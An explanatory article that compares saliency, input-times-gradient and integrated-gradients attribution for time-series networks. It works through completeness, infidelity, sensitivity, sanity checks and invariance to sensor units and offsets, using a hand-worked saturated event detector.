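# Saliency, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients on time-series models: stability and faithfulness compared

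## What the three methods compute and how they are judged

Saliency, input × gradient and integrated gradients (IG) are attribution methods, which score each value in a neural network's input for its part in one of the network's outputs. All three use the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of that output with respect to the input values. Computer scientists published them between 2013 and 2017, mostly for photographs, and others have since applied them to heart and brain recordings, machine sensors and forecasts. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a domain expert cannot easily tell whether a heatmap over a time series is right, whereas anyone can see whether one falls on the dog in a photograph. Comparisons of the methods therefore rely on numerical criteria, and the results depend heavily on what each criterion measures.

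### The grid and the output

A multivariate time series is a grid with one row for each channel (a sensor, an electrode, a price) and one column for each time step. A pen-movement recording with 3 channels and 182 steps has 546 cells. Here $x_{i,t}$ is the value of channel $i$ at time $t$, and $f(x)$ is one number that a trained network returns for the whole grid. In classification, $f(x)$ is the score of one class; in forecasting, it is one predicted value, such as the demand at noon tomorrow. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) describes an attribution map as a grid of the same shape as the input, with one score per channel and time step. Each map explains one chosen output, so a forecast of 24 hourly values has 24 maps.

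For a classifier, the user must also choose whether to attribute the raw class score or the softmax probability, which is computed from the scores of all classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score to generate images typical of a class, because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. An attribution map of the probability likewise mixes evidence for the chosen class with evidence against the others.

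### Three uses of one gradient

Saliency is the gradient itself, usually without its sign:

$$\text{saliency}_{i,t} = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding input matters. Close to a given input, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the network's partial derivatives. A cell with a large derivative needs only a small change to move the output a lot. For colour images, they kept the largest of the three colour derivatives at each pixel. The same step on a time series would merge all channels into a single row, so time-series studies generally keep the full grid.

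Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the value at which the network computed it:

$$\text{input} \times \text{gradient}_{i,t} = x_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

The usual citation for input × gradient is *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which mainly introduced a rival method, DeepLIFT, and used input × gradient as a comparison. The paper describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Setting $x_{i,t}$ to zero changes it by $-x_{i,t}$, so the output changes by about $-x_{i,t}\,\partial f/\partial x_{i,t}$, and the score is the amount the output would lose. In a linear model the estimate is exact.

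IG replaces the gradient at the input by an average of gradients along a route to it. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a signal that stands for "no information", and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

$$\text{IG}_{i,t} = (x_{i,t} - x'_{i,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\, d\alpha$$

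In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the line. With a baseline of all zeros and $m = 1$, the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues give equals the value times the gradient at the input, which is input × gradient. With that baseline, the two methods differ only in where they take the gradient, so they give the same result for a linear model.

Suppose a network forecasts electricity demand in megawatts, and the derivative of its forecast with respect to temperature is −3 megawatts per degree at a reading of 10 °C. Saliency gives 3 megawatts per degree, or −3 if the sign is kept. Input × gradient gives −30 megawatts, an estimate of how much the forecast changes when the reading is 10 °C instead of 0 °C. If the derivative averages −4 between a baseline of 0 °C and the reading of 10 °C, and no other input differs from its baseline, IG gives −40 megawatts,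 which is the actual difference between the forecasts at those two temperatures.

So the methods estimate different quantities. Saliency describes how the output would respond to a small change in a reading. Input × gradient and IG divide up an output, or a difference between two outputs, among the readings. Their scores are in the unit of the output, while a saliency score is in the unit of the output per unit of its channel. Saliency scores for a thermometer and a pressure gauge are therefore not directly comparable unless the channels have been put on a common scale. The methods can also disagree about a single reading. If a reading is zero but the output's derivative with respect to it is large, saliency gives it a high score, while input × gradient and IG with a zero baseline give it a score of zero. Neither score is a mistake, but researchers who rank the methods on one scale have to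 decide which quantity they want.

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) follow earlier work in calling the first kind of score local and the second global, and advise comparing scores of each kind separately. Few time-series benchmarks do this.

### Signs, defaults and cost

The sign of a gradient and the sign of a contribution mean different things. In the demand example, the derivative stays at −3 if the temperature drops to −5 °C, but input × gradient changes from negative to +15 megawatts because the cold reading now raises the forecast. Taking absolute values of a gradient discards the direction of the response, while taking absolute values of input × gradient or IG removes the distinction between readings that raise the output and readings that lower it. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign in their published maps, and Shrikumar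 and colleagues showed only the positive part of input × gradient in their image comparison.

Many users get signed or absolute scores according to their software's defaults, without noticing. Ismail and colleagues, among others, used Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020). Captum's saliency method returns absolute values unless the user sets the option `abs` to false, whereas its input × gradient and IG methods keep the sign. A benchmark that runs all three with default settings therefore compares one unsigned map with two signed ones. If it then sorts the cells from highest to lowest score, a strongly negative derivative goes to the top of the saliency list, while a strongly negative IG score goes to the bottom of the IG list.

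According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the library uses an all-zero baseline for IG if the user gives none. By default, it also multiplies the averaged gradient by the distance from the baseline. If the user switches off `multiply_by_inputs`, IG gives only the average gradient, which is a local score in the sense of Yeh and colleagues. Papers do not always make clear which version they used. For example, Ismail and colleagues describe IG as the average gradient along the path from a reference point and do not mention the multiplication.

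Saliency and input × gradient each need one forward and one backward pass through the network per example and output, and no baseline. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, IG needs a forward and backward pass for every step of the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of its target in most cases, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly non-linear translation network. Captum uses 50 steps by default, so 100 recordings require 5,000 forward and backward passes with IG, compared with 100 for either of the other methods. A stability test that recomputes each map for 20 noisy copies of the recording raises the IG total to 105,000, which helps to explain why evaluations often use small subsets of the test data.

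### Completeness

A map is complete if its scores add up to the difference that it should explain:

$$\sum_{i,t} \phi_{i,t} = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $\phi$ stands for the attribution. IG has this property for almost any network in use, up to the error of the sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. Captum can return the gap along with the map. Input × gradient is complete only in special cases, and saliency makes no claim to be.

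Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. A method that assigned the whole difference to the first time step would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG credits the whole change of 1 to the first input, which is the one that limits the output. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, credits each with one half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other seems "somewhat subjective". They and later writers have shown that certain sets of axioms single out the straight-line path of IG. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that each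 of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Infidelity

Infidelity tests a map as a prediction. Yeh and colleagues subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input, use the scores to predict how much the output will fall, and average the squared error over many perturbations:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^\top \phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

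Lower scores are better. Some papers, such as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), reverse the sign so that higher means more faithful, so readers need to check the direction before comparing papers.

The formula multiplies each score by the size of a change in the input, so the scores must be per unit of input. The signed gradient meets this requirement, but the absolute gradient loses the sign. If the true slope is −3 and the perturbation is one degree, the output changes by −3 but the absolute gradient predicts +3, giving a squared error of 36 where the signed gradient would have none. IG and input × gradient scores already include multiplication by an input change, so multiplying them by the perturbation gives a number in the wrong unit. For these maps, the sensible prediction is the sum of the scores of the cells that the test returns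 to the baseline, which corresponds to the adjustment that Yeh and colleagues describe.

The choice of perturbation also strongly affects which method has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that for very small changes to one input at a time, the gradient is the map with the lowest infidelity. If the only perturbation is the full step from input to baseline, a map has the lowest infidelity when it is complete, which favours IG. "Lower infidelity" therefore has a clear meaning only when the perturbation is specified. A map of zeros has an infidelity equal to the mean squared change in the output, so a method with higher infidelity predicts that change less accurately than simply assuming the output stays the same.

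### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity, from the same paper, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by no more than a radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

Evaluators estimate max-sensitivity by sampling random noise and keeping the worst case, so the reported number is a lower bound on the true maximum. Doubling every score in a map also doubles its max-sensitivity, so comparing saliency with integrated gradients means little unless the evaluator first puts the maps on a common scale.

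The name is easily confused with the "sensitivity" axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires a nonzero score for any input that changes the output on its own. Gradients violate this axiom where the output has flattened out (saturation). Löffler and colleagues call resistance to noise "robustness" and use "stability" for agreement between the maps of recordings in the same class.

### Removal and randomization tests

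Removal tests use only the order of the scores. The evaluator ranks the cells of a recording, replaces the highest-ranked ones step by step with some neutral value, and records how the class probability or the accuracy falls. A steep fall counts in favour of the map. Löffler and colleagues condense the curve into one number,

$$S = -\frac{1}{N L} \sum_{X} \sum_{l=0}^{L} p_c(X'_l)$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings, $L$ the number of steps, $X'_l$ the recording after $l$ replacements and $p_c$ the probability of the class. In a second version they replace a whole stretch of signal around the top-ranked point, since neighbouring samples tend to carry the same information, and they warn that each version favours maps that match its own way of removing things. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, also run the test backwards: they begin with an empty signal and add points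 until the original prediction returns. Ismail and colleagues remove cells until they have taken out a fixed share of the total score, where most others count cells. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted the whole family of tests, because a score may drop simply because the network never met anything like the altered input in training.

Randomization tests check whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the map before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised the false labels with more than 95% accuracy, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes in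 these tests, it cannot help to debug the model.

Working with images, they found that the plain gradient passed. For input × gradient and IG, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible through several rounds of randomization. This is partly because the factor $x_{i,t}$ does not depend on the weights, so large input values still produce large scores, but with arbitrary signs. That may not fully explain the result, because the plain gradient, which lacks this factor, behaved similarly when Yeh and colleagues randomized only the last layer of an image network. The correlation of absolute values was 0.61 for IG and 0.57 for the plain gradient, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 when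 signs were kept.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence, since a noise map that depended on the weights would also change. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test's outcome also depends on the data. On tasks they designed for this purpose, guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that had failed the original tests, passed along with the plain gradient.

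### When stability and faithfulness conflict

A constant map, the same for every input, has a max-sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible value, but contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure. They also note that if the model's output changes sharply with small changes in the input, a faithful map has to change too, and smoothing it would hide the model's real behaviour. A low max-sensitivity is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

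Stability and faithfulness can sometimes improve together. Yeh and colleagues also show that if a map varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby, so removing the excess variation can improve both. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an input, cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For the local form of IG, max-sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52. The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the gradient's max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. The theorem holds only under conditions on how fast the model and the map vary, and the experiments covered only images.

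## A saturated event detector, worked by hand

A model with two relevant inputs is small enough for a reader to check every score on paper. Take a detector that adds two neighbouring samples of a short signal, $a$ and $b$, ignores all the other samples, and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$f(a, b) = \min(1, \max(0, a + b))$$

An output of 1 means that the signal contains an event, and an output of 0 means that it does not. While the sum of the two samples lies between 0 and 1, the output equals the sum. Below 0 and above 1 the output is flat. A network can compute this function with two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

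$$f(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The −1 is a bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. Without it the two terms would cancel, and the detector would always return 0.

### A strong event

Suppose the samples are (3, 1). Their sum is 4, so a small change to either sample leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is (0, 0). Saliency is therefore (0, 0), and input × gradient is (3 × 0, 1 × 0) = (0, 0). The samples the detector never uses also score zero, so neither map distinguishes them from the two that triggered it.

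For IG with a zero baseline, the straight line runs through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $4\alpha$. The gradient is (1, 1) until $\alpha$ reaches 0.25 and (0, 0) after that, which makes the average 0.25 for each sample. Multiplying by the samples gives (0.75, 0.25), and these scores add up to the output, 1. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use a general formula for IG in any model that applies a single function to a weighted sum. For this detector it reduces to

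$$\text{IG} = \frac{f(a,b)}{a+b}\,(a,\ b)$$

so IG divides the output in proportion to the samples.

Saturation is the usual argument against plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the one-input function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and has zero gradient at $x = 2$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network that, like the detector, saturates once its inputs add up to more than 1.

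Approximating the integral with a finite number of points can miss some or all of the sloping part of the line. With 10 equally spaced points ending at the input, only two fall where the inputs sum to less than 1, and the scores add up to 0.8. With 50 points, they add up to 0.96. For an event ten times as strong, (30, 10), the exact scores are still (0.75, 0.25), but the slope ends at $\alpha = 0.025$. A 20-point approximation then misses the slope completely and returns (0, 0), the same as input × gradient. These scores fail the completeness check because they should add up to 1.

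### Noise at the kink

For a weaker event, the sum may lie close to 1, where the output stops rising. Adding 0.02 to one sample is then enough to cross the kink:

| | Samples (0.75, 0.24) | Samples (0.77, 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.99 | 1 |
| Saliency | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Input × gradient | (0.75, 0.24) | (0, 0) |
| IG, zero baseline | (0.75, 0.24) | (0.762, 0.238) |

The output rises by only 0.01, but the saliency map moves by 1.41 in straight-line distance, input × gradient by 0.79 and IG by about 0.013. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same kind of jump in a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input passes 10, input × gradient jumps from 0 to just over 10, although the output is barely above zero.

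A deep network has a kink for every ReLU, so a little noise can cross many of them, and each crossing can change the slope. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2017 that in standard feedforward networks the correlation between gradients at different inputs decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. They called these "shattered gradients" and found that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, slow the decay. Also in 2017, Smilkov and colleagues attributed noisy saliency maps of images to sharp local fluctuations in the gradient and proposed SmoothGrad to average them out. In the detector, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both samples and averaging the gradients gives about 0.53 per sample before the step and 0.47 after it, instead of 1 and 0. SmoothGrad does not help with the strong event at (3, 1), where the average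 gradient is still zero because noise of this size practically never brings the sum below 1.

IG can jump as well. If the samples are (0.5, −0.49), their sum is 0.01, the whole line from the baseline lies on the slope, and IG gives (0.5, −0.49). If the second sample falls to −0.51, the whole line lies on the flat part below zero, and IG gives (0, 0), although the output has changed by only 0.01. This happens because the baseline sits exactly on the lower kink, so an arbitrarily small change of direction can move the entire line from one side to the other. IG therefore does not always behave as smoothly as it does at the upper kink. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), which examines attribution maps in terms of gradient shattering, notes that IG maps are often noisy too.

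Bhusal and colleagues derive limits on how far each map can move in a one-layer model with a smooth activation function. For saliency, the limit grows with the function's curvature, so it keeps increasing as a rounded corner approaches a sharp one. The limit for IG also includes the curvature, multiplied by the distance to the baseline. Near the detector's upper kink, this limit is much larger than IG's actual movement, but near the lower kink large movement is a real risk.

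At the strong event, the stability ranking reverses. Moving from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) leaves saliency and input × gradient at zero and shifts IG to about (0.756, 0.244). By max-sensitivity, the two zero maps are perfectly stable there, but this is as uninformative as the stability of a constant map. The ranking on real recordings therefore depends partly on how many lie near a kink and how many lie deep in saturation, which has to be measured.

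### Removing one sample or both

In the strong event, an all-zero map correctly gives the effect of removing either sample alone. If an evaluator replaces $a$ with zero, the output stays at 1 because $b$ is enough to trigger the detector. Replacing only $b$ also leaves it at 1. Replacing both lowers the output to 0, and IG's total matches that drop. No pair of scores can match every removal, because the single removals require two zeros while the joint removal requires a total of 1.

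*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) turns this conflict into a general test called Sensitivity-n. A map passes for a given $n$ if the scores of any $n$ inputs add up to the change in output from setting those inputs to zero. Scoring each input by its own removal passes for $n = 1$, and IG with a zero baseline passes when $n$ is the total number of inputs. The paper proves that none of the methods it examines, including input × gradient and IG, can pass for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

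We can choose between maps by averaging each map's squared error over the three removals. The removals actually lower the output by 0, 0 and 1.

| Scores for (a, b) | Predicted fall without a | Predicted fall without b | Predicted fall without both | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| IG: (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Shapley: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
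| Best fit: (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The Shapley method gives each sample one half because whichever is added first takes the output from 0 to 1. The best-fitting scores add up to only two thirds instead of 1, so they are not complete. The ranking also depends on the equal weights. If the evaluator tests only single removals, input × gradient has no error and IG has an error of 0.31.

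Removal tests on real networks can show the same split. For an image of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero in the order of their scores. Ranking pixels by their individual effects lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG order lowered it more. They suggest that many central pixels had little effect individually but a good deal together. In tests on 1,000 examples per dataset, with 100 random sets of inputs for each set size, scores from single removals always predicted the effect of removing small sets better than that of removing large ones.

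Ties cause a further problem for the zero maps. Suppose the detector's signal has 100 samples. IG ranks $a$ and $b$ at the top, so the output in a removal test falls to 0 at the second step. Saliency and input × gradient give all 100 samples the same score. If the software breaks ties at random, it takes about 67 steps on average to remove both $a$ and $b$. Input × gradient therefore does much worse than IG on this test, even though its scores correctly predict the effect of removing any one sample alone.

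### Why the scores of IG add up

The proof of completeness reduces the many inputs to one variable, the position $\alpha$ on the line from baseline to input. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at that position. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i,t} (x_{i,t} - x'_{i,t})\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and, by definition, the sum of the IG scores on the right. For the strong event, $g(\alpha) = \min(1, 4\alpha)$ has a slope of 4 over the first quarter of the line and 0 after that, so the slope integrates to 1.

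The proof allows kinks at isolated points on the line, but it requires the output to be continuous. If the detector jumped from 0 to 1 when the sum reached 1, its slope would be zero on both sides of the jump, and IG would return (0, 0) even though the output had changed. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet the condition.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that completeness is a theorem about the method, not a finding about a particular dataset or model. A correct total therefore isn't evidence that the map describes the model well.

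### When input × gradient equals IG

Ancona and colleagues proved that input × gradient and zero-baseline IG agree for linear models. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) extended this result to ReLU networks without biases, which are generally not linear.

The argument rests on scaling. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, and the same goes for a weighted sum without a bias and for average or maximum pooling. A whole network of such layers therefore satisfies $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to an input gives

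$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

where the left-hand derivative is the slope at the point $\alpha x$. After division by $\alpha$, the slope at every point between the baseline and the input equals the slope at the input. The average in IG is then simply the gradient at $x$, and multiplying it by $x_{i,t}$ gives input × gradient. In these networks input × gradient is therefore complete, and a user can have IG's map without its many passes.

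The equality is also a disadvantage for IG, which jumps wherever input × gradient jumps. The detector's lower kink was an example, because the unit that causes it has no bias.

With a bias, doubling a ReLU's input no longer doubles its output. In the ReLU with a bias of −10, an input of 11 gives a gradient of 1, so input × gradient gives 11, but the output has risen only from 0 to 1, and IG gives 1. Doubling a sigmoid's input does not double its output even without a bias. A sigmoid unit with an input of 4 returns about 0.98. Its slope there is 0.018, so input × gradient gives 0.07, while IG gives about 0.48, the full rise from the baseline output of 0.5.

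The strong event needs a bias for the same reason. A network that scales with its input cannot level off as a signal grows stronger, so this saturation comes from biases or from functions such as the sigmoid. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from several standard networks and reported only a small loss of accuracy in two application areas. Most networks in use have biases, and LSTMs also contain sigmoid gates, so a user cannot assume that the two methods agree for these networks. A sensor's zero level also matters, because the scaling is relative to zero.

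### What completeness does not guarantee

Completeness ties the scores to the difference between two outputs, which may reveal little about the model's behaviour near the input. Consider three models with a single sample $a$:

$$\begin{aligned} f_1(a) &= \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(a - 1) \\ f_2(a) &= \text{ReLU}(a - 2) \\ f_3(a) &= \text{ReLU}(a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a - 2) \end{aligned}$$

All three models return 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at $a = 3$, so IG gives the sample a score of 1 in each. But if $a$ increases slightly from 3, the output of $f_1$ stays the same, $f_2$ rises and $f_3$ falls. Their gradients at $a = 3$ are 0, 1 and −1 respectively, so the gradient distinguishes the models where IG does not.

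*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. IG qualifies, as does SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods. Suppose a user relies on one input's score to decide which of two behaviours the model shows when that input changes, such as rising or falling. For any rule based on the score, the user's worst-case rate of correct answers for models with one behaviour and the worst-case rate for models with the other add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

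The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must put some weight on values outside the range the user asks about, as a zero baseline usually does. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a suitable piecewise linear continuation elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but only if they have biases. Without biases, the slope is constant along the line from zero to the input, so dividing a zero-baseline IG score by the input value recovers the slope. The three example models depend on their biases.

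A worst-case theorem does not show how attribution methods perform on typical trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. They tested how well each method predicted whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. IG and SHAP were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. None of the datasets was a time series, and both questions concern changes near the input, which favours local methods. The results are evidence against using IG to predict the effects of such changes, but not against using it to divide the difference in output from a baseline among the inputs.

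Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. At (3, 1), the detector's zero gradient remains correct until the sum has fallen by 3. At (0.75, 0.24), the gradient of 1 is correct only for increases of up to 0.01. They recommend querying the model directly at many nearby inputs. For 10 inputs and a model with a known limit on its slope, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would catch over 90% of relevant responses without false alarms, but the evaluations needed grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

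Later theoretical papers have extended the result more than disputed it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show that plain gradients have a similar problem. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. A model's gradient at one input is not informative in this sense if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but it becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. They also suggest reporting whether an explanation remains valid in a region around the input, which the detector's gradients do not show.

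Correlated inputs can get different scores in networks with nearly the same outputs. If $a$ and $b$ are almost always equal, as neighbouring samples of a slow signal are, one network may learn to use $a + b$ and another $2a$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlation no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where stable means that separately trained models give the same ranking. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for individual inputs fail even on simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups. In the detector, a score of 1 for the pair and 0 for each sample alone exactly reproduces the effects of all three removals for the strong event.

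## Changing a sensor's units or zero level

The numbers in a recording depend on choices unrelated to the signal. One laboratory may log a voltage in volts and another in millivolts, or one amplifier may add a constant voltage that another leaves out. If engineers adjust the model to match, its output stays the same for every recording. With a fixed zero baseline, none of the three methods gives the same attributions after every such change, even though a user might expect it to.

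The detector from the worked example adds two samples and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For a weak event with samples of 0.3 and 0.1 volts, it outputs 0.4. Switching to millivolts multiplies both samples by 1,000, so the engineer makes the model divide them by 1,000 before adding. If an amplifier adds 5 volts to each sample, the engineer makes the model subtract 5 from each, which is equivalent to a bias of −10 on their sum. The output is still 0.4 after either change.

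| | Original | Units × 1,000 | Offset of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | (0.3, 0.1) | (300, 100) | (5.3, 5.1) |
| Saliency | (1, 1) | (0.001, 0.001) | (1, 1) |
| Input × gradient | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | (5.3, 5.1) |
| IG, zero baseline | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.204, 0.196) |
| IG, baseline moved with the data | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) |

### Units and channel rankings

When a sensor's units change from volts to millivolts, its saliency falls by a factor of 1,000, because a change of one millivolt has a thousandth of the effect of a change of one volt. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients stay the same because the larger sample values cancel the smaller gradient.

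If every channel is rescaled by the same factor, the saliency ranking stays the same. But if the engineer converts only $a$ to millivolts, saliency gives 0.001 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, which were tied before. Similarly, suppose a forecast of electricity demand changes by 3 megawatts per degree Celsius and by 1 megawatt per hectopascal of air pressure. Saliency ranks temperature first. If pressure is measured in bars instead, the same effect becomes 1,000 megawatts per bar, and saliency ranks pressure first.

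Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes this dependence. If temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and pressure one of 8 hectopascals, the scores become 15 and 8 megawatts per standard deviation, whatever the original units. But the ranking then depends on the dataset. At a site where temperature has a standard deviation of only 2 °C, its score drops to 6 and pressure ranks first, even though one degree has the same effect.

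The noise radius in a stability test such as max-sensitivity is in the sensor's units. If an evaluator converts the data from volts to millivolts but leaves the radius at 0.02 instead of changing it to 20, the test uses a thousandth of the original noise.

### Offsets and the zero point

Adding 5 to both samples does not change the slopes, so saliency stays the same. Input × gradient now adds up to 10.4 for an output of 0.4, and almost all of that sum comes from the amplifier's offset.

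The zero-baseline IG scores still add up to 0.4, but $a$ and $b$ now score nearly the same, whereas $a$ originally scored three times as much as $b$. On the line from (0, 0) to (5.3, 5.1), the sum of the samples is $10.4\alpha$, and the detector responds only when this exceeds 10, in the last 3.8% of the line. The average gradient is therefore 0.4/10.4, or about 0.038, and each score is this average multiplied by the sample, 5.3 or 5.1. Because the detector responds on so little of the line, numerical estimates of the scores are also less accurate. With 20 equally spaced points ending at the input, only the last falls in that part, and the scores add up to 0.52 instead of 0.4.

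The scores change because the user is now comparing the event with a different signal, not because of an error in IG. A reading of 0 after the change is the same voltage as a reading of −5 before it. Moving the baseline to (5, 5) along with the data restores the original scores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance. It requires the attributions to stay the same when someone stretches or shifts an input, changes the model to compensate, and applies the same stretch and shift to the baseline. In their example, the attributions should be the same whether a model receives temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

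*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gives a short proof that, for the family of methods that includes IG, attributions don't change when an input and its baseline are rescaled or shifted together. Rescaling by a factor $c$ multiplies the input's distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the derivative by $c$, so the two effects cancel. A shift leaves the distance unchanged. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use this invariance as one of five axioms that together uniquely determine IG.

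The Fahrenheit example in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) requires the baseline to stay at the same absolute temperature, so a baseline of 0 °C has to become 32 °F. Software that fills in zeros by default breaks this condition because it uses 0 °F, which is about −18 °C.

Input × gradient has no baseline that can be shifted along with the sensor's zero level, so its scores change when the zero level does. In the demand forecast from the first section, a reading of 10 °C with a slope of −3 megawatts per degree scored −30 megawatts. In Fahrenheit, the same reading is 50 °F, the slope is −1.67 megawatts per degree, and the score is −83 megawatts. In kelvins, the score is −849 megawatts. A user can avoid this by choosing a reference value and multiplying the gradient by the reading's difference from it, but that is no longer plain input × gradient.

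All this assumes that someone has corrected the model. If a sensor drifts and nobody corrects the model, the model's output can change, and a faithful attribution map may have to change too.

### The input-shift experiments

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made the offset problem widely known in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. This gave a second network with the same weights, predictions and 98.3% accuracy as the first. They used the term "input invariance" for the requirement that both networks have the same maps.

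The gradient maps were identical, but the maps of input × gradient and zero-baseline IG differed. After the shift, black pixels have the value −1 and white pixels the value 0, so the zero baseline is now a white image instead of a black one. The white strokes of the digit match this baseline and receive a score of zero. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the dataset as the baseline, the baseline shifted with the data, and the IG maps were identical.

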